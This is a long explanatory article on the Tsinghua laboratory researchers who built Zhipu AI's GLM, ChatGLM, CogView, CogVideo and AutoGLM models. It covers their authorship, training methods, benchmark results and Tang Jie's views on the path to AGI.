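# The researchers behind Zhipu AI's GLM, ChatGLM, CogView and CogVideo models

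## The Tsinghua laboratory and the people who built GLM and ChatGLM

Zhipu AI, known outside China as Z.ai, is a Beijing company that develops the GLM family of large language models. These programs learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it, and can then answer questions, write code or operate other software. The company was founded in June 2019 and grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG), a laboratory in Tsinghua University's computer science department. KEG's professors and students did much of the work on its first models. Zhipu has been listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange since January 2026.

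Before the language models, KEG was best known for AMiner, an academic search system. Tang Jie, now a Tsinghua professor, launched it in 2006, the year he finished his doctorate there. AMiner helps users find experts on a subject, and it has to match each paper to the right person when several researchers share a name. Tang writes on his university homepage that it covers 200 million papers and over 136 million researchers. AMiner is built on a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links, such as a link between a person and a paper they wrote. The laboratory also worked on graph neural networks, which learn directly from networks of links.

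In a January 2026 talk, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Tang recalled that KEG was doing well internationally in graph neural networks and knowledge graphs when, in 2019, it "firmly paused both of those directions" and everyone moved to large models. His publication list suggests a more gradual change. It includes several graph neural network papers from 2022 and 2023. Liu Xiao, a student who co-led the GLM-130B model, was also first author of a knowledge-graph paper in 2022. Caixin Global (2026) also dates the company's full commitment to large models later, after OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020. So Tang probably settled on a direction in 2019, and the laboratory's people followed over the next few years.

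Tang is Zhipu's chief scientist, Zhang Peng is its chief executive and Liu Debing is its chairman. An AI-generated summary on Caixin Global's site listed these posts in the summer of 2026, and Tang called himself chief scientist in January. Some Chinese reports wrongly call him the CEO. Tang handles the technology, Zhang sells it and Liu Debing raises capital. They met at KEG, which Zhang joined in 2005 after his master's degree. Liu Debing came to Tsinghua as a senior engineer in 2013.

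Li Juanzi, another Tsinghua professor, is often listed as a co-founder alongside Tang, but Caixin Global's account of the founding includes only Tang, Zhang and Liu Debing. Her role in the models is unclear. She is not an author of the first GLM paper or the GLM-130B paper, and the 2024 ChatGLM report includes her in its long author list without specifying her task. Dong Yuxiao, a member of KEG's faculty, led the GLM-130B team jointly with Tang and gave detailed public talks on ChatGLM in 2023.

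### What an author list can show

The model teams have no public organisation chart, so any account of who led what has to rely on their papers. In computer science the first author is normally the person who did the most work, often a student. First authorship is therefore good evidence of hands-on work, but it doesn't reliably show who chose the project or secured its funding.

Many papers add a note that two authors contributed equally, which corrects for the fact that only one name can come first. Du, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *GLM*, attach such a note to Du Zhengxiao and Qian Yujie. Qian was at MIT at the time, so even a joint first author need not belong to the laboratory or the company. The same paper has two corresponding authors, Tang and Yang Zhilin. Corresponding authors handle questions about a paper and are usually the senior people who supervised it, but the label gives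 no idea how closely. (Yang went on to found Moonshot AI, a Zhipu competitor.)

A contribution list is better evidence than author order because it ties names to tasks. The most useful one is in an appendix to *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022), though it is the team's own description and covers one project at one time. Some author lists give no information about rank. *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists its authors alphabetically by given name, so Zeng Aohan comes first.

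### How GLM learns

GLM stands for General Language Model, and in 2021 the name referred to a training method. OpenAI's GPT, one of several types of language model at the time, processed text from left to right and predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word). Google's BERT processed a whole sentence with some tokens hidden and predicted the hidden ones. Du and colleagues wanted one method that would work for both writing, which GPT was good at, and tasks that depend on understanding a passage, which BERT was good at. They called it autoregressive blank infilling.

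Take a sentence of six tokens, counting each word as one: *The lab trained models last year*. Suppose the training program hides two spans, the single token *trained* and the pair *last year*. It swaps each span for one blank, however long the span was, which leaves *The lab [blank] models [blank]*. Then it shuffles the hidden spans. Say *last year* comes up first. The model now makes five predictions:

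| Step | What the model can see | What it should predict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *The lab [blank] models [blank]*, and a signal to fill the second blank | *last* |
| 2 | All of that, plus *last* | *year* |
| 3 | All of that, plus *last year* | end of the span |
| 4 | The sentence with its blanks, the finished span *last year*, and a signal to fill the first blank | *trained* |
| 5 | All of that, plus *trained* | end of the span |

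Inside a span the order always runs left to right. Between spans it is random, so that over many examples the model learns to use each span as a clue to the others. For this ordering, training pushes up the sum

log p(*last year* | sentence with blanks) + log p(*trained* | sentence with blanks, *last year*)

and the full objective is the average of such sums over all possible orders of the spans. With two spans there are two orders.

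GLM also gives each token two numbers to mark its position. The first is its place in the sentence with blanks. *Last* and *year* both get a 5 here because their blank is the fifth item. The second is its place within the missing span, and is zero for visible words. Neither number indicates how long a missing span is, so the model has to learn when to stop. This suits real use, where nobody knows the length of the answer beforehand.

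GPT would have only *The lab* as context when predicting *trained*. GLM would also have *models* and, in this ordering, *last year*. BERT uses context from both sides, but it would mask *last* and *year* separately and predict each independently. If *last year* and *in Beijing* were both plausible endings, it could produce *last Beijing*. BERT also needs the right number of masks, which reveals the length of the missing text.

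The program hides spans of random length, averaging three tokens, until at least 15% of the text is hidden. A variant hides a single span covering half or more of a document, which makes the task close to ordinary GPT-style text generation.

Du and colleagues tested the method on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. With the same training text and network sizes as BERT, the smaller GLM averaged 70.7 to BERT's 66.1, and the larger averaged 77.0 to BERT's 72.0. GLM's lead was narrower against RoBERTa, a BERT variant trained on much more text, at 82.9 to 81.5. The models were small, with 110 million and 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so the results didn't show whether the advantage would hold at a thousand times the size.

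### GLM-130B

The group's first very large model, WuDao 2.0, from 2021, had 1.75 trillion parameters, but it was a sparse model, with its parameters divided among 480 "experts", only some of which are used for any given token. According to Caixin Global, Zhipu then went back to smaller GLM models because of the cost and time of training, but decided in late 2021 that models above 100 billion parameters generalised better. GLM-130B came out of a brainstorming meeting at KEG that December. The aim was to build a model in Chinese and English that was at least as good as GPT-3 and free for anyone to download. It would be dense, meaning that it would use all its parameters on every token.

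Zeng and colleagues describe who did what in unusual detail. Zeng Aohan and Liu Xiao were the "student leaders" and the only two people listed for large-scale training and monitoring. Zeng also worked on the code, architecture, parallel computing, evaluation and compression. Du helped write the code and design the architecture. Tang was project leader and, with Dong, a team lead. Zhang Peng is listed among the technical advisers. Zeng, Liu Xiao and Du did part of the work as interns at Zhipu, which suggests how closely the laboratory and the company were linked.

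During the first attempt at training, in January 2022, hardware failed at random, memory ran out and the model would not converge. The team had more than 30 failed trials. One ran for a week before anyone found that different parts of the machine were loading mismatched data, so the model was learning from inputs paired with the wrong answers. A Tsinghua group that specialises in parallel computing helped with the bugs.

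The final run lasted from 6 May to 3 July 2022, on 96 servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each, and covered 400 billion tokens, about half Chinese and half English. The model has 130 billion parameters because that was the most that would fit on one of those servers. It is a little unclear who supplied the servers. The paper lists Zhipu as sponsor, but Dong's slides include thanks to the Jinan supercomputing centre for this run and to Zhipu for ChatGLM's. Perhaps Zhipu paid for the servers and the Jinan centre hosted them.

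The instability had a common root. To save memory and time the team did most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which overflow easily, and in a network this deep some values grow very large. Three remedies worked together:

- DeepNorm, a way of rescaling the signal between layers, kept the values in the deeper layers within bounds. It multiplies each layer's input by a constant (for GLM-130B's 70 layers, the square root of 140, or about 11.8), adds the layer's output and normalises the sum.
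- The team computed the attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on the others, in 32-bit precision.
- They cut the gradient of the embedding layer to a tenth. This layer turns tokens into vectors, and sudden jumps in its gradient (the signal that tells training how to adjust the parameters) tended to come a few steps before a collapse.

The last trick came from CogView, the laboratory's 2021 image generator. The final run still diverged three times late in training, and the team recovered by shrinking the gradient further.

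They then compressed the finished model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which cut the memory it needed to about 70 gigabytes, little enough to fit on four RTX 3090 gaming cards. Accuracy hardly changed. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, went from 44.75 to 44.80, and the score on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, went from 80.2 to 79.5. Other open models of that size had only reached 8 bits. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to GLM's weights, which fall in a narrower range than those of GPT-style models and so lose less precision when rounded.

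Against GPT-3 the results were good, though less lopsided than a glance at the first two BIG-bench figures would suggest:

| Test | GLM-130B | GPT-3 (175B) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five worked examples | 44.8 | 43.9 |
| LAMBADA | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| BIG-bench-lite, no examples | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| BIG-bench-lite, three examples | 15.1 | 13.2 |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 11.7 | 14.6 |

On BIG-bench-lite, a set of 24 varied reasoning and knowledge tasks, GLM-130B's large lead over GPT-3 mostly disappears once both models see three examples. Zeng and colleagues suggest this is because 5% of the training tokens came from 74 datasets of tasks with written instructions, which probably taught GLM-130B to do tasks without examples and may have made it worse at learning from them. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25, the margin is under one point. Stanford's independent HELM evaluation in November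 2022 also put GLM-130B about level with GPT-3. This was an achievement for a university group, and the model's openness made it more useful, although GPT-3 was by then more than two years old.

### From GLM-130B to ChatGLM

GLM-130B was a base model that could continue a text but had little training in conversation. The group had already started tuning it on instructions when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues credited ChatGPT with pushing them further. They wrote pairs of prompts and good answers from scratch, trained the model to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning), and began working out how to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to guide the training. The developers did most of the annotation for this first generation themselves.

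ChatGLM-130B went online on 14 March 2023, and the group released the weights of a much smaller model, ChatGLM-6B, the same day. ChatGLM-6B had 6.2 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens. Its 4-bit version needed only 6 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it could run on an ordinary gaming PC. It got far more attention than the team had expected, and Dong counted two million downloads by late May.

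The first ChatGLM-6B was also weak, scoring 1.5 out of 100 on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. ChatGLM2-6B, released in June and trained on more and better data, scored 25.9, and the base version of ChatGLM3-6B scored 72.3 in October. The group retrained each generation from scratch, roughly every three months, and this pace of improvement is better evidence of the group's ability than the first release.

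It is less certain who led ChatGLM than who led GLM-130B, because the 2024 report lists its authors alphabetically. The same people most likely led both. Du, Zeng, Liu Xiao, Dong and Tang are all listed. The first three, who are the younger researchers, are also first authors of papers on components and tests used in the report: Du on how abilities emerge as training loss falls, Zeng on training models to act as agents, and Liu Xiao on two of the benchmarks. Dong and Tang co-authored all of these papers. This pattern is consistent with a core team continuing under the same two supervisors, but it does not prove it, and others may well have run the product side.

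The three researchers' employers in late 2026 are unconfirmed. The 2024 list gives Zhipu and Tsinghua as joint affiliations for the whole team without assigning anyone to either, so it does not show which of the three were company employees then.

### The "generational gap"

Two months after the launch, KEG's public tone was sober. In a slide deck of May 2023, *从千亿模型 GLM-130B到ChatGLM的一点尝试* (roughly, "From GLM-130B to ChatGLM: some attempts"), Dong wrote that the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed that a generational gap remained in "our" research on large models. The sentence appears near the start and again near the end, over a timeline of the laboratory's models that ends in a question mark. "Our" could mean KEG or China, but China seems more likely because the deck also discusses American national strategy and the chip restrictions on China. Dong repeated the line in July in *ChatGLM*,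 and Tang used it in *GLM*, a Chinese keynote in 2024.

The dates support Dong's view. GLM-130B arrived 27 months after GPT-3, the model it was meant to match. ChatGLM followed ChatGPT by only three and a half months, but OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day ChatGLM came out. As remedies, Dong proposed longer training (he thought most large models had too little), better data, and models that learn from interacting with users and the web and from reflecting on their own output.

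A remark attributed to Tang in 2026, that GLM-130B came a year and a half before ChatGPT, is harder to reconcile with these slides. Dong dates the start of the project to December 2021 and the release to August 2022, and Tang also gives August 2022 in his 2024 keynote, *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*. The release therefore came less than four months before ChatGPT, and the first meeting about the project only about a year before. The original GLM paper, from March 2021, preceded ChatGPT by 20 months, which fits the remark better, so it may conflate the training method with the model. The comparison is loose in either case, because ChatGPT was a conversational product and GLM-130B was the kind of base model that OpenAI had built in 2020.

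## The people who built CogView and CogVideo

KEG's image and video generators came from a smaller group than its language models, and the same few names recur. *CogView* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presented the first of these generators. Its first author was Ding Ming, then a Tsinghua student, followed by Yang Zhuoyi, Hong Wenyi and Zheng Wendi, who each became first author of a paper on a later model in the same line. Teng Jiayan had joined them by 2023.

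| Model | Date | First authors | Tang Jie | Dong Yuxiao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogView | May 2021 | Ding | last author | not an author |
| CogView2 | April 2022 | Ding | last author | not an author |
| CogVideo | May 2022 | Hong and Ding, equally | last author | not an author |
| CogView3 | March 2024 | Zheng and Teng, equally | last author, joint corresponding author | joint corresponding author |
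| CogVideoX | August 2024 | Yang and Teng, equally | last author, corresponding author | co-author |

The first two papers have no note on contributions, so the case for Ding as their leader rests on author order. It is still fairly strong, because Ding is also joint first author of *CogVideo*. By March 2024 Ding worked at Zhipu. *CogView3* (Zheng, Teng et al., 2024) lists Ding, Dong and Tang as corresponding authors, and the first five authors as students who did the work while interning at Zhipu. Ding had apparently moved from building the models to supervising the work, though not entirely, since *CogVideoX* (Yang, Teng et al., 2024) lists Ding as one of six core contributors, with Yang, Teng, Zheng, Huang Shiyu and Gu Xiaotao.

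Tang is listed last on all five papers, where the head of a laboratory usually appears. The papers don't show which technical ideas were his. Dong is listed only from 2024 onward.

### CogView: pictures as tokens

A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 of them, far too many for a transformer (the kind of network behind GPT and GLM) to predict one at a time. CogView therefore shortens the picture first:

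1. An encoder network divides the picture into a grid of 32 by 32 squares and describes each square with a list of 256 numbers.
2. It replaces each list with the nearest match in a "codebook" of 8,192 such lists. A square is now a single token, the number of its codebook entry, and the picture is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.
3. The training program puts the caption's tokens in front of the picture's, and one transformer learns to predict the whole sequence from left to right.
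4. To make a new picture, the transformer reads a caption and produces 1,024 picture tokens one by one. A decoder network turns them back into pixels, with some blur.

For each captioned picture, training pushes down the sum

−log p(caption) − log p(picture tokens | caption)

When Ding and colleagues removed the first term in small experiments, the model produced pictures unrelated to the text. They guessed that learning to predict text helps, even though the user always supplies the caption, because it builds knowledge that the model then uses for the picture. OpenAI's DALL-E, which used the same basic design and came out a few months earlier, gave the term less weight.

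CogView had 4 billion parameters and was trained on about 30 million pairs of pictures and Chinese text, using 512 Nvidia V100 chips. About half of the captions were machine translations from English.

Keeping the training stable was the hardest part. An ordinary transformer of this size broke down within 1,000 steps because of the same 16-bit overflow that later affected GLM-130B. Values in its deep layers reached between 10,000 and 100,000, and normalising them involves squaring them, which gives numbers too large for the 16-bit format. Ding and colleagues found two remedies.

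The first, Precision Bottleneck Relaxation, reorders the arithmetic so that the largest numbers never appear. Attention gives every token a score *s* and then applies a function called softmax, which turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the weights unchanged, so the program can compute

softmax(*s*) = softmax((*s*/32 − max(*s*/32)) × 32)

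Dividing by 32 keeps the scores small while the program finds the largest. The program then subtracts that score from all of them, so none is above zero. It protects normalisation in a similar way, by first dividing a layer's values by their maximum, which doesn't change the result.

The second remedy is Sandwich LayerNorm. Each part of a transformer layer computes a correction and adds it to a running signal. The common design normalises only the input to that computation. CogView also normalises the result before adding it, so that large values can't keep growing from layer to layer. In a small test with 64 layers, all runs failed except those with both remedies. The group later used the first remedy in a 10-billion-parameter GLM, so the image work helped the language models well before GLM-130B.

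CogView's results were good, but its large lead over DALL-E depended on blurring the pictures. The usual measure, FID, estimates how far a set of generated pictures differs from real ones, so lower is better. On photographs from the MS COCO collection, CogView scored 27.1 and DALL-E 27.5, while two older systems scored 26.5. When both the real and the generated pictures were blurred, the gap between CogView and DALL-E became much wider, for instance 13.9 to 45.5. The blurring followed DALL-E's own test procedure, but it hides fine detail, which was CogView's weak point.

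Human evaluators more clearly preferred CogView to older systems. Fifty-nine people picked the best of five pictures for each caption. They chose CogView's 37% of the time and a real photograph, blurred by CogView's own encoder and decoder, 59.5% of the time. Three older systems together received about 3.5% of the choices. DALL-E wasn't in this test because OpenAI had not released it, whereas CogView's code and weights were open.

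CogView was slow because it generated tokens one at a time. In *CogView2*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2022) had a 6-billion-parameter model draft a picture of 20 by 20 tokens, enlarge it to 60 by 60, and then redo most of the tokens in many small windows at once. This cut the number of successive model runs at the larger size from 3,600 to six, and the whole system was about ten times faster than CogView. Its training method was similar to GLM's blank infilling but simpler, with patches of a picture as the blanks.

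### CogVideo: key frames first

Video was harder, partly because there was less data. The largest collection of annotated videos at the time had 41,250 videos, while the web had billions of captioned pictures. Earlier systems also cut videos into clips of fixed length. If a video of someone drinking is cut into four clips, one may show only a hand lifting a glass but still be captioned "drinking", so the model learns the wrong meaning.

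Hong, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *CogVideo*, got round the shortage by building on CogView2, which already knew what things look like. They froze its 6 billion parameters and gave each layer a second attention channel that looks across frames. The layer then mixes the two:

α × (CogView2's attention) + (1 − α) × (new attention)

where α is a set of learned numbers between 0 and 1. The new channel starts as a copy of the old one, so before any video training CogVideo behaves exactly like CogView2. Without the freezing, large corrections early in training would quickly have ruined what the image model knew.

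Hong and colleagues varied the frame rate of the training clips. Each clip has five frames, sampled at the lowest rate in a fixed set that yields five frames from the video, so that they cover as much of the action as possible. The rate is placed before the caption. Two models then generate a video. The first takes a caption and a low rate, such as one frame per second, and produces five key frames covering four seconds. The second inserts a new frame between each pair of neighbours, using the frames on both sides, and repeats this to reach two, four and then eight frames per second. The five frames become 9, then 17, then 33, close to the 32 frames in the published four-second samples. CogView2 enlarges the frames from 160 by 160 pixels to 480 by 480.

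The two models each add 1.7 billion parameters to the same frozen 6 billion, for a total of 9.4 billion. They were trained on 5.4 million captioned videos.

Reusing CogView2 improved the results. On one test set, a version that started from random parameters scored 166 on FVD, the video counterpart of FID, where lower is better. Starting from CogView2 lowered the score to 125, and pretraining on video lowered it further to 108, so most of the gain came from the image model. A version that generated video in one stage, without filling in frames between key frames, scored 121 at best.

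Comparisons with other laboratories' systems are less convincing. On UCF-101, a set of videos of human actions, CogVideo's FVD was 626 and the best competitor's was 332 (lower is better). In a test with 90 evaluators, about half chose CogVideo as the best system, but its two outside competitors couldn't generate video from captions, so a separate program had to sort their clips into categories afterwards. CogVideo mattered more because anyone could download it. Hong and colleagues believed it was probably the first large open text-to-video model.

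### The change to diffusion

By 2024 the group had switched from token-by-token prediction to diffusion for its new image and video models, as most of the field had. Researchers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to pictures and having the network estimate the originals. To generate a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the caption. It works on the whole picture at every step, so it can still revise any part.

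CogView3, with 3 billion parameters, used relay diffusion, a method whose development Teng had led in 2023. It makes a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, enlarges it, adds noise and starts a second round of diffusion from the halfway point. The second round can correct faults from the first, and few of the steps take place at the larger size, where each step takes more computation. Zheng and colleagues measured 10.3 seconds for a batch of four pictures, against 19.7 for SDXL, a leading open model. Human judges preferred CogView3 to SDXL in 77.0% of comparisons when a language model had expanded CogView3's prompts into fuller descriptions, and in 74.8% when SDXL got the same expanded prompts. SDXL did better on FID, where lower scores are better, with 26.3 against CogView3's 31.6.

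CogVideoX brought diffusion to the group's video models, along with a new form of compression. CogVideo had encoded each frame separately. Yang and colleagues compressed video eightfold in width and height and fourfold in time. A block of 8 by 8 pixels across four frames, which holds 768 colour values, shrinks to 16 continuous values rather than entries in a codebook. Compressing neighbouring frames together greatly shortens the sequence and reduces flicker.

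Text and video then enter the transformer as one sequence. The numbers representing words and video can differ greatly in scale, so CogVideoX normalises the two separately in each layer, with different learned adjustments, and then processes them with shared parameters. In tests, this worked better than treating them alike or giving them separate networks with the same total number of parameters. Yang and colleagues called the design an "expert transformer", which is a little misleading because, as *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) explains, it does not send tokens to different experts the way WuDao 2.0 did.

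The group also had much more data by then, about 35 million clips averaging six seconds, and 2 billion pictures. Most of the clips had no useful caption, so the group generated captions by having one of its own models describe individual frames and OpenAI's GPT-4 combine the descriptions. Yang and colleagues then trained Meta's Llama 2 to imitate GPT-4's summaries more cheaply. CogView3's captions had also depended on GPT-4V, so the group was relying on American models to prepare its data even in a field where it was strong.

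CogVideoX came in two open versions, with 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, and could produce ten seconds of video at 16 frames per second and 768 by 1,360 pixels. In 2024 the larger model beat eight other systems on five of seven automatic measures. The team chose the measures and left out some, such as colour, that tend to reward simple, static videos.

Human evaluators also compared CogVideoX with Kling, one of the best closed systems in July 2024. CogVideoX scored higher on all four criteria, with a published total of 2.74 to 2.17. The four scores add up to about 2.60 and 2.23, so the lead was probably smaller than the published totals suggest. Video generation changes quickly, and these results only cover systems from mid-2024, two years ago.

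### Vision since 2025

Zhipu's later reports on visual models mostly cover understanding pictures rather than generating them. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes two open models, with 106 billion and 9 billion parameters respectively. In both, an encoder turns pictures or video frames into vectors, and a small adapter fits these to a GLM language model, which answers in text. For video, the input includes a timestamp after each frame so that the model can tell how far apart events are. The larger model equalled or beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 22 of 42 benchmarks.

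GLM-5V-Turbo, from April 2026, is for agents that have to read screens, web pages and documents. It scored 94.8 on reproducing a web page from a picture, against 77.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but it scored lower than Claude on operating a desktop computer, with 62.3 against 72.2.

The contribution list in *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026) is the best evidence of who stayed. Hong Wenyi and Gu Xiaotao are the technical leads. Wang Weihan and Xu Jiazheng, who worked on CogVideoX, are core contributors, and Yin Da, who co-wrote the first CogView paper, is also on the list. Tang and Dong are listed as "academic advisors", but so are Zhipu's chief executive and chairman, so it is hard to infer much from that label.

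Hong is the clearest case of continuity, going from third author in 2021 to technical lead in 2026. Ding, Zheng, Yang and Teng are not on the GLM-5V-Turbo list. They specialized in generation and GLM-5V-Turbo is a model for understanding, so their absence doesn't mean they left. In August 2024 Ding was at Zhipu and the other three were at Tsinghua. Their affiliations in late 2026 are unconfirmed.

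Zhipu introduced another image generator, GLM-Image, in January 2026, according to a reference in *FlashAR* (2026), a paper on speeding up such models. Zhipu called the model "auto-regressive" in the announcement's title, so GLM-Image returned at least partly to CogView's method of predicting tokens in order. It is unclear who led the work. Users of GLM-5V-Turbo can add GLM-Image as one of 15 separate skills.

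Zhipu has also moved vision into its main product. GLM-5.4 appeared in the company's subscription for programmers on 23 November 2026 with support for images, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Zhipu had not yet published a technical description, so the team behind the model is unknown. The emphasis on vision fits Tang's view that AGI will need to combine several senses. Image generation now looks secondary to vision for agents and coding, and it is unclear how much priority video generation still has.

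## Tang Jie and his colleagues on agents and the path to AGI

R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, prompted Zhipu to redirect its resources towards coding in early 2025. According to 36Kr's *智谱创始人唐杰发内部信* (2026), a news report on a later letter by Tang, he thought R1 had more or less ended the search for a better chatbot. Zhipu therefore "bet" on coding and reasoning, which agents would need. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. In the January 2026 talk that ChinaTalk translated, Tang described two options: a model that reasons and writes code, or a more interactive one that helps with research. Zhipu chose the first without dropping the second.

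Zhang Peng, the chief executive, was less impressed by R1. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, he called it an advance in cost and engineering that followed "the same broad path" as earlier models. The two views are compatible, because even if R1's method was familiar, a free model of that quality probably left little to gain from building another chatbot.

### GLM-4.5 and the game it couldn't write

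Zhipu released GLM-4.5, its first big result from the bet, on 28 July 2025. The model has 355 billion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, a return to the sparse design of WuDao 2.0. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes how the team trained separate specialist models for reasoning, agent tasks and chat, then taught a single model to imitate all of them.

The coding agent learned by reinforcement learning, with automatic tests in place of human ratings:

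1. The team collected problem reports and proposed code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and paired them with tests that a computer can run.
2. The model makes several attempts at the same task, each in an isolated environment.
3. The tests decide the reward, say 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. Each attempt gets a weight equal to its reward minus the average reward for that task. Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely.

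If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Tasks therefore can't be too easy or too hard. In experiments with a smaller model on maths problems, the team got better results by switching halfway to problems the model had failed in all eight attempts but could solve at least once in 512.

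When progress on agent tasks slowed, the team used the trained model's answers as the starting examples for another round of training on harder tasks. In this way, Zhipu was using its models to train their successors on a small scale a year before Tang made this a central aim.

| Test | GLM-4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 64.2 | 70.4 | 69.1 |
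| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 37.5 | 35.5 | 30.2 |
| TAU-bench, retail (customer service) | 79.7 | 80.5 | 70.4 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 26.4 | 14.7 | 49.7 |

Zhipu ranked GLM-4.5 third overall on 12 benchmarks. In a separate trial, human experts worked through the same 52 programming tasks with GLM-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. GLM-4.5 won on 21 tasks, tied on five and lost on 26. GLM-4.5 was close to the best American coding models of that summer, but still behind them.

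Users soon found a weakness that these scores had not shown when they asked GLM-4.5 for a playable version of *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single prompt. Tang admitted in January that the model couldn't do it and produced lots of bugs. A game needs an interface, rules and scoring that all work together, whereas a bug fix changes one part of a program that already works. Tang kept the same method but collected many more programming environments with checkable results, to cover a wider range of tasks.

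This only partly worked. GLM-5, from February 2026, has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and its team adapted it to seven Chinese chip platforms. *GLM-5* (2026) acknowledges that in Zhipu's own tests of building web interfaces, the model met most individual requirements but trailed Claude Opus 4.5 in completing whole tasks. The gap was also large on chains of linked coding tasks, where an early mistake can break later work. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, for example, would finish 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time.

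GLM-5 solved 42.1% of the problems on SWE-rebench, which uses new problems that a model is unlikely to have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 52.9%. GLM-5's predecessor, GLM-4.7, solved 41.3%, and the difference between the two GLM models is well within the margin of error. GLM-5's average gain of about 20% on eight better-known benchmarks therefore probably overstates how much it improved at unfamiliar programming work.

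Later versions did better. GLM-5.2 came out in June and accepts up to a million tokens of input. 36Kr reported that it equalled or beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several core measures. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model, so all of its gains came from further training. Zhipu reported a 50% improvement on its own coding test, in a description reproduced by Interfaze. According to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2*, the evaluator Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.3 a score of 60 on its general index in August, level with the Chinese model Kimi K3. GLM-5 had scored 50 in February, though the index may have changed in between.

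### Who led this work

The GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 reports name their technical leads, which makes the credit clearer than it was for ChatGLM. Zeng Aohan, Lv Xin, Zheng Qinkai and Hou Zhenyu led both models, and Du Zhengxiao, Chen Bin and Yin Da joined them in leading GLM-5. Zeng and Du, who worked on GLM-130B as students, were leading the company's main model four years later. Yin had worked on the first CogView. Tang, Dong Yuxiao and Li Juanzi are among the advisers on both models.

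Liu Xiao, the other student leader of GLM-130B, is on neither list. Liu led AutoGLM, an agent that operates phones and web browsers by reading the screen and tapping, typing or clicking. *AutoGLM* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) lists its authors alphabetically except for Liu at the front and Dong and Tang at the end, which is good evidence that Liu led the work.

The AutoGLM team found that existing models often chose the right next step but clicked in the wrong place. The team split the job between a planner, which describes the target in words, such as "the 'Submit' button on the bottom right", and a second model, which turns the description into screen coordinates. On a set of 165 web tasks, this raised the success rate of an older GPT-4 model from 18.8% to 36.4% without retraining the planner.

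They also trained their own planner. A small GLM model trained on about 1,000 demonstrations scored 22.4% on the same web tasks, but then the team ran out of demonstrations and tasks. So they took instructions the agent had failed to carry out, generated easier and harder versions, filtered them with a critic model, and used those that passed for the next round of training. They limited how far each round could change the model so it wouldn't lose what it had learned. The finished AutoGLM scored 55.2%, compared with 18.2% for GPT-4o.

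On phones, AutoGLM completed 89.7% of common errands, such as ordering coffee, in seven Chinese apps, but only 36.2% of tasks on AndroidLab, an academic benchmark. Even in the seven apps, about one errand in ten failed, which matters when money is involved. In Zhang's example, AutoGLM fills a shopping cart but leaves him to confirm and pay. Zhipu published the model and tools in December 2025, with support for more than 50 Chinese apps, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI open sources AutoGLM* (2025).

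Liu and colleagues also argue that agents matter for AGI because the internet mostly records what people know and contains little about how they make decisions. A model has to learn that by acting and seeing what happens, and they consider general intelligence unlikely without such practice. In 2023, Dong had similarly proposed models that learn from users and the web. The paper adds that agents should "augment, not replace, human capabilities", and that gradual release gives people time to adapt and researchers time to find risks. Tang co-signed the paper, though his later plans go well beyond assisting people.

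### What Tang thought was missing in January 2026

In his January talk, Tang compared models with human learners and asked what the models still lacked. He first named the ability to combine sight, sound and touch into one perception. He thought agents would need this for long tasks on phones and computers, and eventually in the physical world.

Tang's next item was memory and continual learning. People have short-term, working and long-term memory, and Tang added a fourth level, the knowledge that humanity writes down. Current models learn mainly during training and don't learn from their work afterwards. His last item was self-awareness, which starts with a model explaining why it produced something and what its goals are. He was "somewhat supportive" of the idea that large models could develop it, and thought that AI might one day be conscious. Zhang has described a similar five-level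 scale: compressing knowledge, reasoning, self-learning, rudimentary consciousness and full consciousness. He put current models about halfway through the third level.

At the panel afterwards, Tang took a more practical view, judging agents by whether they solve a valuable problem, what they cost, and how fast their developers can ship and improve them. Many early agents failed, he said, because a simple prompt did the same job. If an agent is valuable, the company that supplies its underlying model may build in the same function. Coding is one valuable problem that agents address. Annualised revenue from Zhipu's model service reached RMB 1.7 billion by March 2026, 60 times the level of a year before, according to figures 36Kr took from the company's results.

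Tang also predicted that a new paradigm would "definitely emerge" in 2026, perhaps in continual learning, memory or combining senses. He hoped Zhipu would find it but wasn't sure it would. He reasoned that training on ever more data still helps, but each gain costs more, which gives researchers a strong reason to look for methods that yield more intelligence per unit of investment. University laboratories, which used to have almost no chips, now had enough to join in.

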